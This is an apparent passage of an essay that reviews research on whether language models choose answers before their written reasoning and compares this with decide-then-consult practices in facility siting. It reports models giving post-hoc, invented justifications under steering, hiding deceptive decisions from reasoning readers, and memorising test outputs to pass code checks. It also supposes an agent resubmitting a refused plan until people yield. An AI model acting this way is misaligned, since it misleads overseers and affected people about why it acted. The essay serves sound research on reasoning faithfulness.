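Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model will answer "yes" than to a randomly chosen question that it will answer "no", so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy can make a useless probe look good. If 87 per cent of the answers are "no", a probe that always predicts "no" is right 87 per cent of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5.

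Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model uses the information. Anyone who saw the weather tower on Sears Island could have guessed which site Central Maine Power preferred, but taking the tower down would not have changed the company's plans. Steering tests whether the direction is a cause. While the model is writing, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations:

h′ = h + αw

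The original activations are h, and α sets how hard the researchers push them. An α of 1 turns the average "no" activations into the average "yes" activations, and a negative α pushes the other way. The experiments below often used an α of 4 to 12 or more, well beyond the normal difference between a "yes" and a "no", so the researchers need a control to show that the answers don't change just because the push disrupts the model. The control is usually an equally hard push in an irrelevant direction.

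### Answers readable before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models that had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

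The researchers also changed the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one test they replaced it with an ellipsis, and in another they replaced it with similar reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer. The table gives the range of probe scores across the five models and averages for the other columns.

| Task | Probe AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed by removing the reasoning (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
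|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 | 7 | 68 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 | 1 | 18 |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 | 24 | 36 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 | 6 | 32 |

On anachronisms and social acceptability, the models gained almost nothing from reasoning, and the probes predicted their answers almost perfectly. The probes scored lowest on logical deduction, probably because the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote. On sports, most of the probes scored above 0.9, yet reasoning still made the models about nine points more accurate, so reasoning can help even when an answer is largely predictable in advance.

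For every model and task, steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering by the same amount in random directions. Random steering also flipped a fair number, because a badly disrupted model starts to guess, and guessing flips half of all yes-or-no answers. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random steering flipped fewer answers.

When steering flipped a model's answer, its written reasoning sometimes contained false support for the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and so judged a sentence about him plausible. Another correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, but then concluded that "limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

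The reasoning was more often muddled than an orderly rationalisation, however. Cox and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 flipped answers. In 108 cases, the claims were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. In 47, false claims led logically to the wrong answer, and in 40, the claims were true but the conclusion didn't follow. GPT-5-mini mistakenly classified the other five as sound. The reasoning became more muddled as the researchers pushed harder.

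The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledged that some flips may come from steering the answer itself towards "yes" or "no" without changing an earlier choice. Stopping the steering before the final sentence would distinguish the two explanations, but they left that for later work.

### Decisions to use a tool

Choosing whether to act is more consequential than judging whether a sentence about football is plausible. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's choice between calling an outside tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. The study used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of test requests, When2Call and BFCL.

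Probes predicted the models' decisions before the models produced any reasoning tokens. They scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.90 in the fourth. About 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, the scores dropped, but they were nearly perfect again by the end. The decision predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80 per cent of the time, so the reasoning may still have changed a substantial minority of decisions.

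The researchers then steered the models on 100 new requests for each combination and direction. The abstract gives the share of decisions that flipped as 7 to 79 per cent. At the strongest settings the range was 11 to 79 per cent:

| Model | Push | Flipped on When2Call (%) | Flipped on BFCL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Away from using a tool | 49 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | Towards using a tool | 62 | 53 |
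| GLM-Z1-9B | Away from using a tool | 11 | 58 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Towards using a tool | 21 | 79 |

As a control, they pushed about as hard along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, and this flipped no answers. The evidence is therefore stronger than in the smaller Gemma and Qwen models, where the control, a random push, flipped many answers.

When steering flipped the model's decision, its reasoning often changed to fit. A user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen3-4B's flips towards a tool on When2Call, and 53 of these used invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. Steering away from tools more often produced hesitation.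 When asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model reasoned at length about whether the city name needed a state, then asked the user for more information.

The reasoning may still have influenced the decisions despite these flips. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering Qwen3-4B throughout its reasoning. On When2Call, this flipped 62 per cent of decisions towards using a tool, compared with 29 per cent when the model answered directly. If the reasoning text had no effect on the decision, allowing it should have made little difference. One explanation is that the steering slightly changed the text at each step, and the text then changed the decision.

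The probe scores may also partly reflect the requests themselves. When2Call includes requests that come with no tools, and it is easy to predict without looking inside the model that it won't call one. It would be useful to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the request.

### Answers that the reasoning has to produce

The results for arithmetic are very different. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two models, Qwen 2.5-3B and 7B, work through 200 grade-school maths problems, and interrupted them after each step to demand an immediate answer.

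| Steps written before the interruption | Correct answers, 3B model (%) | Correct answers, 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 14 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 |
| All | 56 | 49 |

After the first step, the 3B model could already answer 3.5 per cent of the problems it eventually got right, and the 7B model 4.1 per cent. The samples were small, so the true shares could be as high as 9 or 10 per cent, but even then the models could not answer most of these problems at the start. The method counts only correct answers, so it would miss a model that settled early on a wrong one.

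Cox and colleagues tested the same two Qwen models and found them almost perfectly predictable on anachronisms. The contrast probably comes mostly from the tasks, since the models were the same, although probing and interrupting measure somewhat different things. A small model may recognise an out-of-place iPhone as soon as it reads the sentence, but it can't add up a shopping bill without writing down the steps.

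Most of Garcia's paper is about how models use finished reasoning that they didn't write. When Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-7B correct working that ended in a wrong answer, the model repeated the wrong answer every time. The larger Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1 per cent of the time. So a small model may need the steps to find an answer but still ignore them when the final line contradicts them.

This complicates a common test, in which researchers damage part of a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. The test may mainly detect whether they damaged the line that states the answer. Cox and colleagues guarded against this by using misleading reasoning that never stated its conclusion.

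*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the tool study. Its model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the text.

| Where they took the reading | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text of the conversation only | 0.631 |
| Activations before reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
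| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the activations revealed little more about the decision than the conversation did. The decision became detectable during the last quarter. Mendi and Bent interpret this as a choice that forms late, but a probe at the end may partly be detecting a conclusion that the model has just written down. They also had only 196 examples, and when they used full conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, they found a modest early signal beyond what the text provided.

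Separate tests showed that the content of the reasoning had a modest effect. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the disruption came from changing the usual format, so Mendi and Bent counted only the difference between the effects of real reasoning and filler.

### Why a readable leaning is not yet a fixed choice

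A probe that seems to detect a model's final answer may only be detecting the next word. A model weighing several options keeps naming them, and just before each name its activations must contain what it needs to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next name and the final answer. They read Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. The probe for the next name was right 96.6 per cent of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1 per cent, against 18.6 per cent for guessing.

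They then swapped in activations from just before the model named a different candidate. The next name changed to that candidate in 70 per cent of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent. Activations can therefore strongly control the next word while having almost no effect on the final answer.

Han and colleagues also found a clear counterexample on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The final answer was much easier to read from Qwen3-8B's activations than the option the model was about to mention, and it was readable before the model had named any option. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, so nobody knows which difference reversed the result. The confusion is also less likely in the studies that read activations before the reasoning begins, because the model is not usually about to name an answer then.

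Another difficulty is that a forecast of the final answer can reflect reasoning that hasn't happened yet. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the chance that a model would be right if it stopped now from the chance that it will be right if it continues. The same distinction applies to what the model chooses. Suppose it would answer "walk" if interrupted but nearly always reaches "drive" if it keeps reasoning. A probe trained on final answers could correctly predict "drive" from the start, even though the reasoning produces that answer.

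A model can also choose against its early leaning. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that the car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's reading was "walk" in five of six runs that went on to recommend driving. Either the model changed its choice very late in those runs, or the oracle was reading something other than the choice. The oracle's answers also depended on how the question was worded. With the model's answer already in view, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when Jo asked it to pick between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked an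 open question.

By the standard used for empty consultations, a model's choice is fixed only if no subsequent reasoning could change it. Probes predicted the anachronism answers almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning changed 68 per cent of them, so most were not fixed. Cox and colleagues described these answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning could still override them. Without intervention, though, the model may never write such reasoning, and its early answer would then stand.

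Repeated runs can show how settled a model's answer is in practice. If a model answers the same question "yes" in 90 runs out of 100, a probe that always predicts "yes" is right 90 per cent of the time, but something after the prompt produced "no" in the other ten. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) uses this kind of measure on puzzles with several valid solutions. It cuts the reasoning at various points, lets the model continue from each cut, and counts how often the model reaches its original solution. That share rose over much of the reasoning rather than being fixed at the start, and it jumped when the model first tried out an assumption.

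Good evidence that a model had already chosen would combine several results. The model would give the same answer across many fresh runs, and when researchers inserted strong contrary facts without stating a conclusion. A single change to the activations before the first reasoning token would flip the answer, while an equally large but irrelevant change would not. None of the four main studies reports all of these results. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues come closest to showing a cause, but they kept changing the activations long after the supposed moment of choice.

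### Task, model and training

Larger models also seem to settle easy questions early. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions that mainly test recall, probes could read the final answer far earlier than another model could infer it from the written reasoning. The paper found genuine reasoning on difficult graduate-level science questions. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 per cent on MMLU and up to 30 per cent on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

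Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the point at which a model settles on an answer depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the question. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced an answer and looked for the largest jump in confidence. The jump came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the reasoning for Google's gemma-4-26B and 43 to 68 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These figures exclude questions that a model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so they do not measure how often models settle on an answer before they reason.

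For agents, the best evidence on timing comes from Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Their agent, also gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. They repeatedly interrupted its reasoning and made it pick a direction. Its preferred move changed six times on average and stopped changing at a median of 49 per cent of the way through. When the text clearly committed to a move, it did so a median of 523 tokens after that point. So the agent was still choosing for roughly the first half of its reasoning, after which the text looked more undecided than the agent was.

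Because four of the studies tested gpt-oss-20b, they give a rough idea of how much the task matters when the model stays the same.

| Study | Task | When gpt-oss-20b's choice was readable or settled |
|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether to call a tool | Highly readable before reasoning |
| Cox and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions | Above 0.9 AUROC before reasoning only on anachronisms |
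| Scalena and colleagues | Maths, logic and science | Settled 43 to 68 per cent of the way through |
| Okcu and colleagues | Moves in a grid | Settled at a median of 49 per cent |

Steering barely changed gpt-oss-20b's answers in the yes-or-no study, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models rely more on what they write because their training rewards reasoning that leads to good answers. This is plausible, but steering did change many decisions by Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models.

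Mendi and Bent tested the effect of training more cleanly, because they started from one model. After training a copy of Qwen3-8B to give its decision directly, they could use a probe to read that decision before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.997. The copy made better decisions than the original did with reasoning, but gave no explanation to inspect. When they made the copy reason again, it performed worse than the original. Training for quick, accurate decisions can therefore move the choice to the start and make the reasoning worse.

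*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines arithmetic and counts a model as committed only if it gives the correct answer at every later interruption. Models often had the right answer at the prompt, lost it during the reasoning, and committed to it only near the end.

Outside researchers can't run probes on a model unless they have its weights, so these studies leave out the strongest commercial systems. The largest models studied, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, both date from 2025. More capable models will probably be able to answer more questions without working through them, which would make early choices more common on any given question. But people will also give them harder tasks, where the first guess is less likely to be the final answer.

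### Self-critique, simulated panels and approval after acting

Models often go back over an answer before they give it. Scalena and colleagues found that much of the text gpt-oss-20b wrote after settling on an answer looked like doubt or rechecking, yet its confidence in the answer hardly changed. They also altered a fifth of the numbers in its reasoning on competition maths problems. The model kept its answer in 95 per cent of runs when the altered numbers came after it had settled, and in 61 per cent when they came earlier.

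That doesn't prove the checking did nothing. A check that finds no mistake should leave the answer unchanged, and the altered text still came after a complete and correct derivation. A better test would insert an error before the model settled on an answer and see whether the later check caught it. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looks at naturally occurring errors instead. In 33.8 per cent of its errors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about pictures, had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint and did not change it afterwards. Because the figure covers only errors, it leaves out any early mistakes that the model later corrected.

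Boppana and colleagues give a more favourable picture of second thoughts, finding that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes also showed a large shift in the model's leaning. This is compatible with Scalena and colleagues' result, because a response can contain one real change of mind and several later checks that change nothing.

None of these experiments involved a simulated stakeholder panel, in which a model writes out the views of, say, a resident, a developer and a regulator before it makes a recommendation. But Okcu and colleagues used a method that would work for testing one. They moved part of the reasoning from one decision into another, and the agent's forced choice followed the transplanted text, while the edits they tried on its activations had little effect. Researchers could likewise replace the panel's objections with equally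 long support for the plan. If the recommendation never changed, the panel's views would not be influencing it.

An agent's log shows whether it asked for approval before or after it sent the email, but it is harder to tell whether an agent that asks first would accept a refusal. The tool-use study doesn't answer this question. When2Call includes cases where the model should ask the user for missing information, but Esakkiraja and colleagues counted asking as one of several ways of not calling a tool. To find out whether the agent's question was sincere, someone would have to answer "no" and see what the agent did next.

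## Which lessons from siting apply to AI systems?

The closest published comparison is about organisations that adopt AI. In *Democratizing AI*, Gilman (2023) drew lessons for AI from decades of public participation in American environmental reviews. Gilman advised involving the public as soon as an agency considers an AI tool, before officials commit to it, and warned that later participation can be tokenistic. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, uses the approval of an AI data centre as an example. Neither work compares decide-announce-defend with a model that chooses before it deliberates, and no other published work seems to. The comparison made here is therefore new, and critics have not yet tested it.

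### Participation washing

An organisation can impose an AI system much as a developer imposes a landfill. In one of Gilman's examples, tenants of a rent-stabilised building in Brooklyn learned in 2019 that their landlord would replace their keys with facial recognition. They worried that the technology was less accurate for women and people of colour and that the landlord would use the data to evict them. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan.

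Researchers call it "participation washing" when people are invited to take part in an AI project without being given real power over it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warned the field against it and pointed to city planning, where some cities require workshops before they grant a permit, but experts can hold the workshops and ignore what people recommend.

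A review of 80 participatory AI projects found that the vast majority consulted people only on narrow implementation details, according to *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) similarly objects that many projects take the AI system as given, so participants never discuss whether to build it. Seabrook's opponents were in much the same position when they argued about cooling water.

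The OECD article also describes a problem that is less common in siting. Many AI projects involve communities during design and then leave them out once the system is running. A landfill stays roughly as the developer built it, but a developer can retrain an AI system every few months, so people who approved the original system may have no say over the retrained version.

### A budget with three claimants

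Suppose a council asks an AI system to divide $900,000 among a library, a bus route and flood defences, and includes residents' comments in the prompt. During training, the model earned one point each for listing the affected parties, weighing different ways to divide the money, and giving reasons.

One version of the model weighs the options before choosing a split, while another settles on the same split as soon as it has read the prompt and then writes the same steps. Both score three out of three. A common training method compares several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here every response scores three, so none beats the average and training favours neither version. The model may end up with whichever habit it learns more easily.

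*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to do something like choosing a site before consultation. Its training examples paired ordinary reasoning text with prompts that gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. A comparison model learned from the same reasoning, but its prompts did not include the answer. A reward based only on the reasoning could not have distinguished the two sets of examples.

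Rewarding good results would help if someone could mark the split right or wrong, because weighing would then earn more reward whenever it led to a better split, but even this doesn't always work. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded correct answers. They measured how much the reasoning mattered by cutting it off at each point and checking how likely the model was to give the answer it had reached with its full reasoning. A score near zero meant the answer was about as likely without the reasoning as with it.

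The score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and rose reliably only on those where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little and was hard to follow, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to encourage a model to weigh considerations only when it must do so to answer correctly.

A budget can't be checked against a correct answer, so trainers may have to judge it by how good the reasoning looks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes evidence that judging this way can favour fluent, confident rationalisation over an honest account. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has a related worry about OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which teaches models to imitate selected examples of good reasoning. If the written reasoning doesn't show how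 a model reached its conclusion, developers cannot be sure what they are reinforcing.

### Two ways for deliberation to be empty

In a siting dispute, residents usually comment after the developer has chosen a site. A model can have every comment in its prompt before it starts writing, so even a choice it makes immediately may take account of what people said.

The council could run two tests to tell these possibilities apart. In the first, it would add a comment reporting that the library roof is about to collapse and see whether the library gets more money. In the second, it would leave the comments unchanged, replace the model's written reasoning with an equally careful case for the library, and again see whether the library gets more money.

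| How the model chooses | Score in training | Split responds to new comments? | Split responds to new reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs in writing, then chooses | 3 out of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses at once, using the comments | 3 out of 3 | Yes | No |
| Chooses at once, out of habit | 3 out of 3 | No | No |

The consultation is pointless for residents only if the model chooses out of habit. If the model chooses quickly but uses their comments, the choice may serve them well, but the model's written reasons could still mislead an auditor who wants to know why the library lost money.

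Real models probably do some of each. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asked two models to think about what was at stake before they acted. This moved their choices towards their own moral judgments more than an equally long task unrelated to morality did. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is easier to interpret, because the other model rarely finished its reasoning within the limit.

A model's reasoning can also change its choice without revealing what that choice will be. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models chose honesty more often when they had to reason first. Other models then read that reasoning, with any statement of the decision removed, and predicted the final recommendation. They correctly predicted about 97 per cent of the honest recommendations but only about 53 per cent of the deceptive ones, which is no better than chance.

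*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes the closest parallel to the budget example. Models compared two patients, attributed responsibility to them for their conditions, and then overwhelmingly chose between them at random. Their judgments about responsibility apparently did not decide who got care. That may have been deliberate, though, since a lottery is a defensible way to choose between patients with equal needs.

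### Where the comparison breaks down

A developer that has already invested in a site cannot easily find out what it would have done with different information. A council that uses an AI model can test this by running the model a hundred times and changing one comment each time. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) counted reproducibility among the advantages of AI over human decision-makers, but noted that AI systems do not automatically store information about their decisions. The council would therefore have to save the prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model.

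Models have a mild form of lock-in. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then usually gave it another model's supposed advice and let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5 per cent of the time when the researchers hid it. Some of the changes were random variation, but the gap suggests that a model is less likely to change its first answer when that answer is visible.

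Hiding an answer is far easier than removing a reactor's foundations. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, and few people would say Central Maine Power did the same. So a model might abandon a good budget because of one forceful objection.

An AI agent's decision is harder to redo once the agent has acted on it. If it has already paid a bus company on a council's behalf, the council may not get the money back. The council may also have signed a long contract for the AI system and praised it in public, which can make it hard for officials to change course even when the model is easy to rerun.

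People affected by an AI system may also have less power to object. Wilsonville sued, and Östhammar could have refused, but library users may not even know that a model divided the budget. An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that the rights to explanation and contestation under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law serve the people whose data a system uses, and do not provide transparency to the general public. Scrutiny of a public body's AI decisions will often require a lawsuit, which library users might struggle to start because a cut to the library is not a decision about any one of them.

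People may also have no reason to suspect that a model made its choice early. Drivers near Boyce could see the company levelling the ground, but people can see only the reasons a model writes. If being allowed to speak is enough to make people find a process fairer, as it was for those who spoke after the decision in Lind's study, convincing reasons could keep them satisfied for years.

Finally, a developer may intend to mislead, while a model may give a misleading explanation without intending to. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cautiously compares models to split-brain patients. In these patients, the half of the brain that controls speech will explain an action that the other half started, without access to the real cause. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, suggests that training gives models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development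 that normally produces it. It calls this "moral ventriloquism", but presents it as an inference from correlations.

Deliberation that starts after a model's answer is fixed isn't genuine, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive, just as consultation by a developer already committed to a site isn't genuine, even if the developer is sincere. But the lack of intent affects the remedy, because a search for signs of lying would miss a model that has simply learned what good reasons look like.

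The people who run the system can still have motives of their own. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt and Raidl, 2022) argues that people who give explanations usually have different interests from people who ask for them, and that after-the-fact explanations are ambiguous enough to manipulate. This problem is worse when a model is easy to rerun. A council that wanted to favour the bus company could run the model until it produced the split the council wanted, with respectable reasons, and publish only that run.

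### Training the choice to depend on the reasons

Yu and colleagues also added their measure of the reasoning's causal importance to the model's reward for correct answers. The reasoning then had more influence on the answers, and accuracy stayed about the same.

In the budget example, suppose the model that weighs before choosing scores 0.4 on this measure and the model that chooses early scores 0.05. Their totals become 3.4 and 3.05, so training now rewards weighing more. The measure would also penalise a harmless quick choice that had used every comment.

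A model could appear to meet this standard by learning to give a different answer whenever someone interrupts it, without ever changing its final choice. Yu and colleagues considered a similar trick for another of their rewards, which favors reasoning that lets a reader work out the answer without seeing the question. A model could earn that reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so they checked the results with a stricter measure that removed such copies, and still found an improvement.

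In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from drawing their answers directly from the prompt instead of from their reasoning. They trained models to give the answer that the reasoning supported, even when the reasoning had been altered to support a different answer, the prompt contained misleading hints, or the prompt had been removed. They also blocked the trained model's access to the prompt while it wrote its final answer. Across three models and four sets of questions, measures of how far answers depended on the reasoning were on average 37 per cent better than with the strongest rival methods.

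An early choice could still pass through the model's activations for the reasoning without appearing in the words, because the model computes those activations while it can see the prompt. Wang and colleagues kept these activations because removing the prompt altogether gave worse results, and they changed the visible text to check that it mattered.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) set three requirements for faithful reasoning in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. The reasoning should be enough to determine the answer, it should include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it should change the answer. They adjusted each training step so that less of what models learned came directly from the prompt.

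In one experiment, models had to repair faulty code but could pass the visible tests by memorising the expected outputs. After ordinary training, models often cheated this way and almost never mentioned it. Three of the four new methods made the cheating much more visible in the reasoning but did not stop it. Similarly, a developer who admits to having bought the land leaves the public better informed but the choice of site no more open than before.

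### What four siting reforms would require

To consult people before committing to a plan, the council would collect all comments before any model proposed a split, and would keep earlier drafts out of the prompt. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a firmer barrier for consequential actions. Independent parties would have to attest that the preconditions had been met, and the system would not judge the agent's reasoning. The council's bank, for example, could withhold payment until groups representing library users, bus passengers and flooded households confirmed that they had been consulted.

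Their signatures would prove only that a consultation took place. The model might still choose a split while reading the prompt. The models that Esakkiraja and colleagues studied often seemed to decide at that stage whether to use a tool.

To keep real alternatives open, the council could have separate runs of the model develop different budget splits, each without access to the others, before another run compares them. The options should include postponing the decision and letting people make it without AI. A model can satisfy this requirement with weak alternatives, like the "dogs" that developers offered beside their preferred sites. The council could test for this by varying the facts across many trial budgets and counting how often each alternative is chosen. One that is never chosen, even when the facts strongly favour it, is included only for appearance. Rewarding the model for choosing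 alternatives a set number of times would not help, because it could meet the target by switching at random.

A right of refusal needs a pause before any money moves and a tolerable default, such as continuing last year's budget for a month. In training, an agent that stops when someone refuses should get as much reward as one that finishes the job. Otherwise it may learn to resubmit the same budget split in new words until people give in. A right of refusal can also mean little because the alternative is worse, as Harwood's council feared.

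Deciding who should be able to refuse is harder. If representatives of the library, the bus route and the flood defences each had a veto, any of them could block a budget that gave them less than they wanted. A refusal should probably send the decision to elected councillors instead of blocking it permanently.

Reporting what a consultation changed is the reform that AI systems could carry out better than developers. Nobody can repeat the Barendrecht siting process without the residents' objections, but a council that uses a model to allocate its budget can run it again without the comments from flooded households. The second run might show that flood defences would have received $150,000 instead of $200,000, and an auditor could check the result.

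Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that supports this kind of prediction. They ran a model on a question with and without a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and rewarded reasoning from which another model could predict the answer to the other version. The training improved detection of a cue's influence by 35 percentage points, but it improved predictions about more general changes to the question by only 2. The trained models could still defer to the professor, as long as their reasoning showed it.

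The improvement did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer, which is a serious gap for consultation because objections are usually arguments against something. A report of changes can also be accurate but trivial. The model could truthfully list ten comments that each shifted $500 of the budget when the rest was never open to change. Following Gilman's advice to tell people at the start which decisions they can affect would make such a report easier to spot.

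### A quick choice followed by an honest check

An experienced budget officer may see a sensible way to divide the money within a minute and then spend the afternoon looking for mistakes. This is fine if the officer would change the split on finding one. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) notes that reasoning written after a conclusion can still be faithful. A model that chooses early and then checks its choice honestly could also be faster than one that weighs everything first.

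The available evidence suggests that models' checks on their own answers seldom change much. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first answer to maths problems. More than 90 per cent of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The extra reasoning raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them, and all five corrections concerned formatting.

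Whether a small number of corrections is a poor result depends on how many first answers were wrong. Correcting two answers out of 100 fixes most of the errors if 97 were already right, but few of them if only 70 were. These studies also tested models from 2025 on maths problems, so newer models may check better.

The council could test its own checker by giving it a split that ignores the library's collapsing roof. The council should not show the checker which split the model preferred, because Gemma held strongly to an answer it could see.

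A checker also needs a well-developed alternative to recommend. The Sellafield inquiry led to a refusal but had no second site to recommend. A checker that can only reject a budget, with no second way to split it, would leave the council in a similar position.
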